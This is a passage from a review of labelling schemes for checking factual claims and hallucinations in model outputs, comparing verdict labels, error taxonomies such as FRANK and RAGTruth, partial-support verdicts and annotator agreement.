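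The analysis is limited because it relies on one model's account of its own reasoning and drops the 21% of examples on which that model disagreed with the benchmark. Those examples probably include many of the harder ones, so the reported share of simple matching may be too high. Part of the problem also comes from averaging across datasets rather than from the labels. Tang and colleagues publish a score for each dataset, and GPT-4's scores ranged from 59% on ExpertQA to 88% on REVEAL.

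Separate scores still don't recover the detail that the labels leave out within each dataset. One claim in the benchmark says thermodynamics includes laws of energy conservation, mass conservation and chemical equilibrium, but its document covers only energy conservation. GPT-4o-mini's output mentioned that the document supported part of the claim, but the benchmark has no label for partial support. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend adding one, as well as reporting separate scores for each domain.

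### Merging refuted and neutral claims

Some researchers merge two labels because people confuse them. *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) collected 22,245 claims from conversations and had crowd workers compare them with Wikipedia. Workers mixed up "refuted" and "not enough information", and some also marked a claim as neutral because they missed a sentence on Wikipedia that refuted it. In other cases the boundary between the two labels is unclear. One claim places the origins of Japanese in prehistoric times, "when many cultures spoke to one another", and the evidence says that little is known of the language's prehistory. The annotators marked the claim as refuted, but four of the six models tested marked it as neutral, and that label is easy to defend.

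Gupta and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they merged both labels into "not supported". This table compares the accuracy of their own model, which did best of the six in every three-label test, with that of a program that always gives the most common label.

| | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with the right evidence supplied | 69.2% | 80.6% |
| Model, with evidence from a Wikipedia search | 51.6% | 69.0% |
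| Most common label every time | 33% | 67% |

These results are from 2021 and the models are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. Merging two labels can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and it removes every mistake between them. It also makes guessing easier. The three labels were equally common in the test set, so two-thirds of the claims became "not supported". With evidence from a search, the model was only about two points more accurate than a program that always answers "not supported". The model could still distinguish the labels, since its average F1 over the two was 67%, while the program would get 40%. But the rise in accuracy from 52% to 69% is little evidence that the checking improved.

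Merging neutral and contradict also removes a distinction that matters for repair. An editor can often correct a contradicted claim from the evidence already found, but a neutral claim needs another search or has to be deleted. Merging also gives false dates the same label as personal remarks with nothing to check, which DialFact labels "not enough information". Such remarks make up 1,389 of its 11,809 test claims.

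### Agreement on two labels

Liu and colleagues provide good evidence that people can apply two labels consistently. Two annotators independently judged 500 claims for each of three datasets. They marked a claim as supported only if the passage established everything in it. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 for films, 0.80 for books and 0.84 for beauty products. About 80% of the film claims were supported, so a kappa of 0.83 means the annotators agreed on roughly 95% of them.

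The task was narrow, though. The annotators compared each claim, a concise statement about one item, with a single passage the system had already chosen. They did not have to search for evidence or decide which of several sources to trust.

Agreement can be much lower with the same two labels. *MiniCheck* checked its training data by having three of its researchers each label 80 pairs of claims and documents. Fleiss' kappa was 0.70 for the 40 pairs built from real news articles and 0.51 for the 40 with documents written by GPT-4. One claim was that a woman had married James Ballard in Spean Bridge, but the document said only that the couple lived there after the wedding. A reader may reasonably infer that they married there too. Using fewer labels does not settle how much a reader may infer, so high agreement in one study may reflect its task as well as its labels.

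### Adding importance to the verdict

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) keep the three verdicts but also label each claim's importance. They argue that an error in the direct answer to a question matters more than an error in an aside. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven language models, and split the answers into claims. Annotators gave each claim a verdict and an importance label. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, the claim that callers normally pay a fee is "main", a claim about hospital charges is "sub" (supplementary), and a remark about the colour of fire engines is irrelevant.

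| Importance | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Impossible to evaluate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 250 | 70 | 140 | 23 | 483 |
| Supplementary | 625 | 172 | 345 | 108 | 1,250 |
| Irrelevant | 54 | 8 | 74 | 44 | 180 |
| All | 929 | 250 | 559 | 175 | 1,913 |
| Share of all claims | 48.6% | 13.1% | 29.2% | 9.1% | 100% |

Three annotators judged each claim from the same set of up to ten web pages, drawn from sources the researchers had approved in advance. This took about nine minutes and cost about $7.50 per claim. Two more people later relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on the verdict for 94% of them and on the importance for 96%. The two relabellers received the deciding passage with each claim, so these figures don't include disagreement over the search for evidence.

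Niwa and colleagues dealt differently with the confusion that led Gupta and colleagues to merge labels. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the others found nothing, that annotator's label prevailed. This keeps the labels separate and treats many of the disagreements between "refuted" and "neutral" as failures to find a passage. The verdicts still depend on each dataset's conventions. When a claim said that an agency had not announced something, and none of the pages mentioned such an announcement, the annotators marked the claim as supported. Annotators for another dataset might well have called it neutral.

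The researchers then tested six models as fact-checkers. This table gives their accuracy when they received the relevant web page.

| Model | All claims | Main | Supplementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.648 | 0.563 | 0.687 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.741 | 0.697 | 0.754 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.699 | 0.648 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.741 | 0.707 | 0.747 |
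| Sonnet 5 | 0.746 | 0.670 | 0.770 |

Every model was less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, and the gap was statistically significant for three models. The mix of verdicts is nearly the same for both types of claim, so it does not explain the gap. Supplementary claims dominate the overall score because there are about 2.5 times as many of them. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, but it did worse on main claims than the three models ranked just below it. A company choosing a fact-checker by overall score could therefore pick one that is weaker on the claims its users care about most.

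The models' F1 scores, averaged over the three verdicts, ranged from 0.69 to 0.77 when they received only the deciding passage, and from 0.46 to 0.71 when they had to find the evidence among the candidate pages. Adding the original question and the full answer made little difference to GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 in most conditions, but sharply lowered the scores of the four smaller open models. When LLM-jp-4 received this extra context along with the deciding passage, the share of claims it called supported rose from 54% to 93%, apparently because it took the surrounding answer as evidence. Stating the date for which a claim should be judged significantly changed only some models' scores, although the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time.

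An editor can use a claim's importance to decide what to repair first, but not how to repair it. For refuted claims, the benchmark's annotators also marked the shortest span of words that could be rewritten to make the claim correct. This shows where the error is but not what type it is. The 559 claims with too little evidence have no such marks, and they outnumber refuted claims by more than two to one.

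## Labels that name the kind of error

Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark which part of a refuted claim is wrong. An error category adds the type of mistake, such as a wrong date, person or cause. Some schemes keep the coarse verdict and add a category to each claim that fails. Others use one longer list of labels that includes "no error".

### The FRANK categories

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) gave an early list of error types in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. They objected to measures that only labeled a whole summary factual or not factual.

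The list draws on two branches of linguistics. Frame semantics divides a statement into a predicate (the event or relation, usually a verb), the main participants, and circumstances such as time and place, any of which can be wrong. Discourse analysis, which studies how statements connect, adds wrong references and wrong links between statements. The last two categories cover statements that nobody can check against the source.

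The source text for their examples says that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, then identify possible vaccines, and finally run successful trials. A COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to be ready in the year the text was written, although clinical trials had started.

| Level | Category | What is wrong | Example (reworded) |
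|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Predicate | The event or relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Frame | Entity | A main participant | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Frame | Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Discourse | Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2019. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. |
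| Discourse | Link | The order or cause that joins two statements | Scientists have to run successful trials and then sequence the DNA. |
| Verifiability | Out of article | The source lacks the information | China has already started trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Verifiability | Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

Three crowd workers read each of 4,942 sentences from 2,250 machine-written news summaries. They first decided whether the sentence was factual. If it wasn't, they chose one or more of the seven categories, or "other".

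| Decision | Fleiss' kappa | Annotators who gave the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an error? | 0.58 | 91% |
| Which kind of error? | 0.39 | 74% |

The second row covers only sentences that all three workers called faulty, so it leaves out those where they disagreed about whether the sentence was faulty. Even on these clearer cases, the average is not much better than two out of three workers choosing the same category.

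Pagnoni and colleagues nevertheless think the categories improved the coarse verdict. The workers' majority answer matched an expert's with a kappa of 0.86 on a sample of 20 summaries, whereas an earlier study with three workers had reached 0.65. The explanation is plausible, because a worker has to find an error before naming it. But the workers had also taken a tutorial and passed a test, and they were checked with planted errors as they worked. Any of these could account for part of the improvement.

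Sorting errors by category gave developers information that an overall error rate could not. On stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, the pretrained models BERTSum and BART wrote faulty summaries 23% and 27% of the time, compared with 62% for one older system. The improvement came from fewer wrong predicates, entities and circumstances, while wrong pronouns and links made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The breakdown also showed that FactCC, an automatic checker trained on artificial errors such as swapped pronouns, was the best of the checkers at tracking frame errors but barely detected discourse errors.

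### Four questions about an error

Later schemes changed the list in several ways. Their categories are easier to compare as answers to four questions, applied here to the claim that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014.

| Question | Answer for this claim | Other possible answers | Use in a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the claim relate to the source? | It conflicts with it. | It adds something the source lacks. | Shows whether the source can supply the correction |
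| Which element is wrong? | The date | The verb, a person, a number, a place | Shows which words to change |
| Which inference failed? | Perhaps none; the writer may have copied the date of the outbreak. | A generalisation, a cause, a condition | Shows what reasoning to redo |
| How serious is it? | Serious in a history of the vaccine, less so in an aside | A scale from slight to grave | Shows what to repair first |

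*Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization* (Chan, Zeng and Ji, 2023) presents FineGrainFact, a system that combines the first two questions. It predicts four error types from AggreFact, a collection that merges the labels of four earlier datasets. In the source text for the examples below, a boy named David is on FaceTime with his father when he sees flames engulfing the house, and he wakes his mother, Marcy Smith.

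| | Intrinsic: misuses material from the source | Extrinsic: brings in new material |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | David was on FaceTime with Marcy Smith. | David was on FaceTime with Maggie Smith. |
| Predicate | David was engulfed and saw the flames. | David was eating and saw the flames. |

The scheme uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" as Maynez and colleagues did. Maggie Smith appears nowhere in the source, so the error is extrinsic. But the source still contradicts the claim, because David was talking to his father, so an editor can correct the error without another search. A scheme meant to guide repairs has to record separately whether the source contradicts the claim.

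FineGrainFact extracts statements of who did what to whom from a document and its summary. It then finds the document statements closest to those in the summary and estimates a probability for each error type. Its F1, averaged over the four types, was 46%, barely above the 45% of BERT, a general-purpose language model trained on the same data. It scored 49% on summaries from the oldest systems but only 35% on those from the newest, released in 2020 or later. It found no error in a summary that attributed a statement by the police commissioner of Sussex to the commissioner of West Sussex. These models are old, but the drop suggests that a classifier's success on crude errors is weak evidence of how it will handle subtle ones.

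In *Face4RAG*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) also labelled failures of inference. They studied Chinese answers that models write from retrieved passages, and based their nine error types on reading questions in China's university entrance examination. One type covers unsupported additions, four cover wrong facts and four cover faulty logic.

| Faulty logic | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | The spiders we usually see come out at night. | The insects we usually see come out at night. |
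| Causal confusion | Big data has spread as information technology developed. | The spread of big data caused information technology to develop. |
| Confused conditions | A scholarship requires good grades, good character and social practice. | Good grades and good character are enough for the scholarship. |
| False inclusion | Exercise improves heart and lung fitness, muscle endurance and resistance to fatigue. | Exercise improves heart and lung fitness, such as muscle endurance. |

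The third example omits a condition, just as the claim about the blood pressure drug left out the diet. FRANK has no obvious category for such a claim, because it leaves out a circumstance rather than getting one wrong.

In the last example, each benefit is in the source and only the words "such as" are wrong. A checker that splits the answer into separate facts may lose the connection between them before it compares anything. The checker in *Face4RAG* keeps logically connected statements together when it splits an answer. With a conventional splitting method instead, its success fell from 93% to 32% on causal confusion and from 90% to 43% on overgeneralisation.

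Faulty logic appeared in only 7% of the inconsistent answers that six language models wrote for the study, compared with 74% for unsupported additions and 28% for wrong facts. The mix varied between models. Unsupported additions made up 78% of GPT-4's errors but 58% of Qwen-14B-Chat's, which included a larger share of faulty logic, at 9%. Qwen-14B-Chat's developers therefore have more reason than GPT-4's to examine how their model handles causes and conditions.

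Studies differ most in how they judge the seriousness of an error. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses written from supplied passages or data. Annotators marked 14,289 faulty spans and assigned each span one of four error types.

| | Evident | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The source says most of the injured travelled by road, and the response says a team airlifted them. | A law bars "disparaging" trademarks, and the response says "disqualified". |
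| Baseless | The data list takeout, and the response adds delivery. | A review praises the happy hour, and the response says it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. |

Niu and colleagues describe evident errors as more severe, but they define an evident conflict as one that is easy to verify, and an error can be easy to verify without being severe. A misspelled name, which they count as evident, may do no harm, while a small change in a legal term may badly mislead a reader who misses it. Their examples of baseless content are also hard to sort. "Subtle" is meant for details a writer has inferred or assumed, yet nobody could infer opening hours from praise of a happy hour.

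In Scarecrow, the annotation scheme from *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021), annotators mark a span, choose one of ten error types and then separately rate the span's severity from 1 to 3. A "she" that refers to a man named Paul rates 1, while "emoticons" in place of "emotions" rates 2, although each is a single wrong word. The scale measures how much an error hinders reading, so a readable sentence with a dangerous drug dose could rate 1. The importance labels of Niwa and colleagues instead measure how much a claim matters to the question. An editor deciding what to repair first needs to know which of these a severity label measures.

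### Overlapping categories and separate axes

When one list contains some labels for how a claim relates to the source and others for which element is wrong, two labels can fit the same error, and annotators have to choose between them. FRANK's example of an out-of-article error shows this. The source says that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started, and the claim says that China has started them. This is an out-of-article error because the claim adds information that the source lacks. But an annotator could also defend "entity error", since the only added element is the participant. FineGrainFact avoids this conflict because its label "extrinsic noun phrase error" records both the relation to the source and the element. Overlaps of this kind may account for some of the disagreement among FRANK's annotators.

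*HalluTruthQA-4K* has a longer list of error types but the same problem. Its builders drew up 5 broad and 22 narrow types from errors that one language model made in Arabic answers. The broad types are factual contradiction, context inconsistency, logical inconsistency, factual fabrication and unusable answers. These mix how a claim relates to the evidence with how the inference failed, and many of the narrow types name the part of the claim that is wrong, such as a date or an entity.

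One question in the collection asks which chapter of the Qur'an contains two places for prostration. The model named the right chapter but gave verse 29 instead of verse 77. The dataset labels this a numeric error, a kind of factual contradiction. It would also fit "citation mismatch", a kind of context inconsistency whose definition mentions wrong verses. An editor would make the same correction under either label, but a developer counting citation errors would miss this one.

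Agreement between experts and reviewers had a kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer contained an error, 0.86 on the broad type and 0.80 on the narrow type. According to the paper, several narrow types require fine judgement, including unsupported claims, citation mismatches, wrong source attributions and over-specific additions. All four belong to context inconsistency, so annotators can confuse them and still agree on the broad type. The kappas are much higher than FRANK's, but the reviewers were checking an expert's existing annotations, which probably raised agreement, while FRANK's workers labelled each sentence from scratch.

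Even with these overlaps, the broad types separate problems that need different fixes. For science questions, 93% of the faulty spans were factual contradictions, which a developer might reduce with better reference data. For questions on Islamic knowledge, 61% were context inconsistencies, so checking the citations would help more.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) groups 11 types of error by what the output fails to match: the instruction, the input, another part of the output, or facts about the world. These types can overlap. For example, if the input gives the correct opening date of a bridge and the output gives a different one, the output contradicts both the input and the facts. The team limits such overlap by deciding in advance which types can occur in each task. In tests, its 14-billion-parameter model correctly distinguished faulty outputs from sound ones in 89% of cases and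 chose the exact label, including "no hallucination", in 83%. It tended to confuse similar types, such as contradictions of the input and contradictions within the output.

With separate axes, annotators answer each question on its own, which avoids the overlap. Suppose a scheme distinguishes two relations to the source, five elements and three levels of severity. An annotator makes three short choices from a total of 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 options, which can form 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 combinations. A single list would need 30 names to record the same information. In practice, a list usually has fewer names, and each name records only part of this information.

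*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) gives an example of what one axis can reveal. Its small model hides each word of a response and tries to recover it from the source. If the best match is too weak, the model flags the word as hallucinated. Of the words manually checked from RAGTruth, 112 belonged to errors.

| | Words | Flagged | Share flagged |
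|---|---|---|---|
| Baseless | 71 | 59 | 83% |
| Conflict | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| Both | 112 | 68 | 61% |

The combined figure of 61% does not describe either group. The groups probably differ because a wrong number often has a counterpart in the source, which the model treats as a match, while an invented detail has none. The sample is small and only one of the two researchers judged it, but the gap is too wide for a few words to explain. This detector alone is not enough for catching wrong figures.

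RAGTruth also has two optional tags. One marks 1,928 spans whose content isn't mentioned in the source but may be true, so that users can decide whether to count them as errors. The other marks errors that come from empty data fields. When describing restaurants and bars, models sometimes read an empty field as "no". This mistake accounted for 209 of the 354 faulty spans (59%) produced by the tested version of GPT-4. All 209 also have the label "evident baseless information", which doesn't identify the cause. Knowing the cause suggests an easy remedy, which is to tell the model that an empty field means "unknown".

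Fine-grained labels can always be merged for a task that doesn't need them. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses 5,767 RAGTruth responses and merges the four error types into one yes-or-no label per response, because its method scores each response as a whole. The paper acknowledges that this leaves the type and severity of the errors unused. Other researchers can return to the original labels, but a team that starts with a yes-or-no dataset would have to annotate it again.

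Even with separate axes, two labels on the same axis can overlap. A wrong year, for example, is both a wrong date and a wrong number, so annotators need a rule for such cases. *HalluTruthQA-4K* classifies wrong years as date errors. Each axis also adds a decision for every claim, so an axis that nobody will use wastes annotators' time.

### One category or several

Whatever the categories are, a scheme must also settle how many of them a claim can have. Let *K* be the number of error categories. A multi-class scheme picks exactly one of them for each faulty claim. A multi-label scheme makes *K* separate yes-or-no decisions and records them as a vector:

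**y** = (*y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*_K), an element of {0,1}^*K*

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if the claim contains an error of kind *i* and 0 if it does not. A claim without errors has a vector of zeros. Multi-class labelling is the special case in which a faulty claim's vector contains exactly one 1. Multi-label labelling allows more possible vectors, and the difference grows quickly with the number of error kinds.

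| Number of categories | Multi-class results, with "no error" (*K* + 1) | Multi-label results (2^*K*) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as in FineGrainFact | 5 | 16 |
| 7, as in FRANK without "other" | 8 | 128 |
| 11, as in HAD | 12 | 2,048 |

The choice between multi-class and multi-label classification also affects how a model learns. A multi-class model usually divides a total probability of 1 among the categories, so if a claim contains two errors, it might give each 0.5 and then report only one. A multi-label model such as FineGrainFact estimates each probability independently, so it can give one error 0.9 and the other 0.8, and report both.

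Scoring is more complicated, though. Suppose the correct vector is (0,0,1,0,0,1,0) and a model detects only the first of the two errors. It gets six of the seven entries right, but a useless model that outputs all zeros gets five. Researchers therefore tend to calculate F1 for each category and average the results, as Chan and colleagues did.

An annotator using FRANK's categories would have to classify two errors in this invented claim: "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014, and China has bought a million doses." The source gives 2019 as the year of approval and doesn't mention any purchase.

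With a decision tree, the annotator answers questions in a fixed order and stops at the first label reached:

1. Does the source establish the whole claim? No, so continue.
2. Does the source rule out any part of it? Yes, the year.
3. Which element conflicts with the source? A circumstance, so the label is "circumstance error".

The label does not record the Chinese purchase. If the second question had been whether the claim contains anything absent from the source, the label would have been "out of article" and the wrong year would have gone unrecorded. The order of the questions determines the label, just as rules of precedence determine a coarse verdict.

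With a checklist, the annotator goes through FRANK's seven categories in order and answers "yes" to circumstance and to out of article, which gives the vector (0,0,1,0,0,1,0). The vector records both kinds of error, but not where the errors are or how many there are, since a wrong year and a wrong place would together produce a single "yes" for circumstance.

With span-by-span labelling, the annotator marks "2014" as a circumstance error and "China has bought a million doses" as out of article. An editor can then see how many errors there are, where they are and what kind each one is. A program can derive the checklist's vector from the spans, but not the reverse.

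The schemes differ in how many error types they allow per text. FRANK's annotators could choose several categories for a sentence, while the *HAD* model gives one type and one span for a whole output. That suits its training data, which GPT-4o produced by inserting one chosen kind of error into each correct text. Its developers acknowledge that real outputs often contain several errors, some of them overlapping, and suggest splitting an output into smaller parts first. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, 396 of the 1,789 faulty answers (22%) contain more than one faulty span.

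Scarecrow gives each span exactly one error type but lets spans overlap, so a single word can have several labels. In one example, "photovoltaic" is marked as technical jargon and is also part of a longer span, "800-megawatt photovoltaic plant", marked as something a reader would have to look up. For repetitions and self-contradictions, annotators also mark the earlier passage that the faulty one repeats or contradicts, because such an error depends on two places in the text.

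Annotators must also agree on where a span begins and ends. In RAGTruth, two annotators were consistent on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Omissions are even harder to annotate because a dropped condition leaves no words to mark. The annotator has to mark a nearby phrase, such as the statement that has become too broad, or label the whole claim.

### Errors that fit no category

One objection to any list of error types is that real errors will fall outside it, a concern Tang and colleagues raised about training data. A checker or annotator with an incomplete list may put a new kind of error in the wrong category, and that label could mislead an editor more than a plain "not supported" would.

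Researchers usually test whether a list of error types is complete by adding an "other" category and seeing how often annotators need it. That category accounted for about 1% of errors in FRANK and 0.23% of inconsistent answers in *Face4RAG*. Both papers take the low figure as a sign that their lists are complete.

That conclusion is too strong, because a list of error types can cover almost everything by including a very broad category. In *Face4RAG*, "hallucination error" means any content that an annotator cannot trace to the source. This category covers 74% of the inconsistent answers and has no subtypes, while the 7% with faulty logic are divided into four types. Such a list rarely needs "other", but for most of the errors an editor learns little more from it than from "neutral". The team also added "other logical fallacy" when it generated artificial test cases, because the four types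 did not cover every way reasoning can fail.

Annotators can also use a catch-all category often. Scarecrow has one called "incoherent", for text that is confusing but fits none of the other language errors. It accounted for about 8% of all annotations in samples of GPT-3's writing.

The other reply is to revise the list of error types using data. Dou and colleagues started with linguistic analysis and errors they had seen in generated text, then refined the types through pilot studies in which 30 workers annotated 60 paragraphs without a fixed set of labels. They saw little use in dividing grammar errors further, because large models made few of them. They also advise later users to merge labels, fall back on broader ones and keep refining the list, so that the definitions don't stop people from reporting problems they find in a text.

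*HalluTruthQA-4K* draws its error types from answers that all come from one 9-billion-parameter model, so other models might make errors that its list doesn't cover. *HAD* takes its types from earlier research and uses GPT-4o to write errors that fit them. Its test set therefore cannot reveal a missing category, which would show up only in errors that models make unprompted.

Revising the list also makes results harder to compare across versions. If a new version merges "wrong date" into "wrong number", a developer can no longer tell whether a model's dates have improved since the old version. Lists with broad and narrow levels reduce this problem, because a team can change the narrow types and still compare totals for the broad ones. Annotators can also choose a broad type when they recognise the general kind of error but none of the narrow types fits.

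## Extra verdicts for partial support, conflict and disagreement

Error categories describe claims that have already failed verification. Other researchers want to change the verdict labels themselves, mainly the neutral one. A claim can be labeled neutral because the source supports only part of it, because sources conflict, or because readers interpret its wording differently. These researchers propose adding verdicts for partial support and conflicting evidence, and recording how the annotators voted.

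### Partial support

A claim has partial support if the source establishes only part of it. This verdict fits the claim that adds "no serious side effects" to the true result of the blood pressure trial. It also fits the claim that the drug and the diet "cure" high blood pressure. The two claims need different repairs, however, because the second is too strong as a whole and has no accurate part to keep.

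Haan (2025), in *SemanticCite*, describes a program that compares citations in research papers with the works they cite. It has four verdicts, and each comes with advice for the author. Haan illustrates the three unfavourable ones with these examples:

| Claim | Source | Verdict | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in the risk of cardiovascular disease. | Some studies found reductions of up to 50%, but results vary. | Partially supported | Add the missing qualifications. |
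| Drinking coffee cures cancer. | Compounds in coffee may lower the risk of certain cancers, but the evidence is inconclusive. | Unsupported | Remove or rewrite the claim, or find another source. |
| Vitamin D supplements prevent all cases of osteoporosis. | Effectiveness varies with age, dose and existing deficiency. | Uncertain | Review the evidence, then add context or consider removing the claim. |

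All three claims overstate the source, and an author could repair each by weakening it. The verdicts differ mainly in how bad the overstatement is, and even that is debatable for vitamin D, since a source that reports varying effectiveness fairly clearly rules out "all cases". The scale adds a distinction in the middle, but its "unsupported" verdict covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it never mentions, which the three labels kept separate.

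A verdict of partial support can also result from how a program checks a claim. SemanticCite compares a sentence with each cited paper separately. If a sentence cites two papers and each establishes half of it, the program may return "partially supported" twice, even though the papers together support the whole sentence and it needs no repair. Haan acknowledges this problem.

GPT-4.1 supplied the reference verdicts for Haan's 1,111 citations, and no human annotators checked them, so the test scores show how well smaller models imitate GPT-4.1. The best of them matched about 66% of its verdicts. Haan also reports a weighted accuracy of 84%, which gives partial credit for near misses by numbering the verdicts from 3 (supported) through 2 (partially supported) and 1 (unsupported) to 0 (uncertain):

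weighted accuracy = 1 − (sum of the distances between predicted and reference verdicts) / (3 × number of citations)

The two accuracy figures imply that the average mistake was about 1.5 steps, not much less than the 1.7 steps expected if mistakes were spread evenly over all pairs of verdicts. This weakens Haan's conclusion that the models mostly make near misses. The order of the verdicts is also questionable, because mistaking a supported claim for an uncertain one is penalized more heavily than mistaking it for an unsupported one, although "uncertain" describes what the checker can tell and not a lower degree of support.

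*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale for reviewers' statements about a manuscript, with the verdicts "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" and "not determined". Its example of partial support is a reviewer's statement that a method outperforms all baselines when the paper shows that it outperforms most of them. With the usual three labels this is a contradiction, because one better baseline makes "all" false. Partial support therefore includes some claims that other schemes would call contradicted, as well as claims that fall between "supported" and "neutral".

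"Partially supported" is hard to separate from the verdicts on either side of it. Two people labelled 300 of the benchmark's 800 claims by hand, and Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues compared these labels with the benchmark's own verdicts. Two language models had assigned those verdicts, and a person had decided whenever the models differed. The labels matched the verdicts for 271 claims. In 20 of the 29 mismatches, either the label or the verdict was "partially supported".

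Using different evidence changed the verdicts much more. The benchmark has two sets of verdicts for the same 800 claims, one based on the authors' replies to their reviewers and the other based on the manuscript.

| Evidence | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' replies | 217 | 310 | 189 | 84 |
| Manuscript | 207 | 93 | 141 | 359 |

Much of the shift probably occurs because authors often accept part of a criticism and dispute the rest, while a manuscript may not address the point at all. The two sets gave the same verdict for only 175 claims, or 22%. With these totals, chance alone would produce about 163 matches, so kappa is roughly 0.02. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues release the 175 as a "high agreement" subset because they take a match as a sign that the claim is clear. That is doubtful, since most of the matches could be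 coincidences. Readers therefore can't interpret "partially supported" well without knowing which text the checker used.

### Six categories reduced to three

*Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also studies citations and combines a middle verdict with named errors. Three experts sorted 1,444 citations into six categories, choosing the one highest in the table when several fitted. The last column adds a likely repair for each category.

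| Category | What is wrong | Severity | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | The cited paper is about another topic. | Major | Replace the reference. |
| Peripheral | The paper covers a related topic but does not discuss the claim. | Major | Find a paper that does. |
| Misreported | The claim gets a value or an interpretation wrong. | Major | Correct it from the paper. |
| Contradicted | The paper states the opposite. | Major | Reverse or delete the claim. |
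| Partially supported | The claim generalises too far or is too strong. | Minor | Narrow or soften it. |
| Accurate | Nothing | Accurate | None |

He and colleagues then trained and tested their classifiers on the three severity labels alone. They say the system should flag doubtful citations for an expert and show how serious they are, and that the type of error is not essential to this. They add that a larger set of labels can make a classifier's task harder. Unreliable annotation does not explain the choice, because annotators agreed about equally well on six categories (Fleiss' kappa 0.748) and on three (0.752).

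This is a sensible decision for a screening tool, and it supports the defenders of coarse labels. It doesn't show that classifiers cannot learn the six categories, because He and colleagues did not test this. Even three labels were difficult. The best of 18 classifiers had an average F1 of 0.69 on 144 test citations when the system prepared the claims and found the evidence itself, and 0.75 when people had done both.

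Merging the four major errors into one category removes every disagreement about which of them applies, yet the kappa hardly improved. Most of the experts' disagreement was therefore probably about whether a citation was accurate, slightly wrong or badly wrong. Partial support lies between the other two categories and borders both.

The severity labels also depend on the type of error. A claim that drops "among carriers of a BRCA1 mutation" generalises too far, so it counts as a minor error even though it could mislead women without the mutation. A slightly misreported percentage counts as a major error. An expert who reviews only the major errors would miss the dropped condition.

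### Conflicting evidence

Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave AVERITEC a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", partly for claims on which reliable sources disagree. Neither "supported" nor "refuted" suits these claims, and "not enough information" is wrong because there is plenty of it. The researchers point out that sources may interpret real events differently and legitimately disagree. The verdict also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. It applies to between 6% and 8% of the claims, depending on the part of the dataset.

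Conflict between sources is a different problem from cherry-picking, which can happen with a single source. Suppose a second trial of the drug and diet finds no fall in blood pressure. The evidence that the treatment works is now conflicting, and an editor should report both trials. Suppose instead that there is only one trial, in which blood pressure fell by 9 mmHg by week 3 and was back to its old level by week 12. "Blood pressure fell by 9 mmHg within three weeks" is true but cherry-picked, and the editor should add the later result.

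Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested a range of systems on four datasets, including AVERITEC. They describe the fourth verdict as almost unpredictable, with an F1 below 0.18 for every model. In their detailed results, two models score slightly higher than that, but these scores don't strengthen the case for using the verdict. This table gives F1 for each AVERITEC verdict, for random guessing and five of the systems.

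| System | Reads evidence | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting or cherry-picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| DistilRoBERTa | No | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Longformer | No | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| AIC CTU | Yes | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

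DistilRoBERTa and Longformer, which have the two highest scores in the last column, receive only the claim as input, so they must have relied on its wording or subject rather than on any conflict between sources. Two systems that were given evidence scored zero, which is worse than guessing.

Usmanova and colleagues blame the low scores on the annotation instructions, which they say mix a decision about contradictory evidence with one about selective use of evidence. That is plausible, but they did not test it by splitting the label. Rarity probably also contributes, since "not enough evidence" is about as rare in AVERITEC and scores nearly as low, even though it does not combine conflict with cherry-picking.

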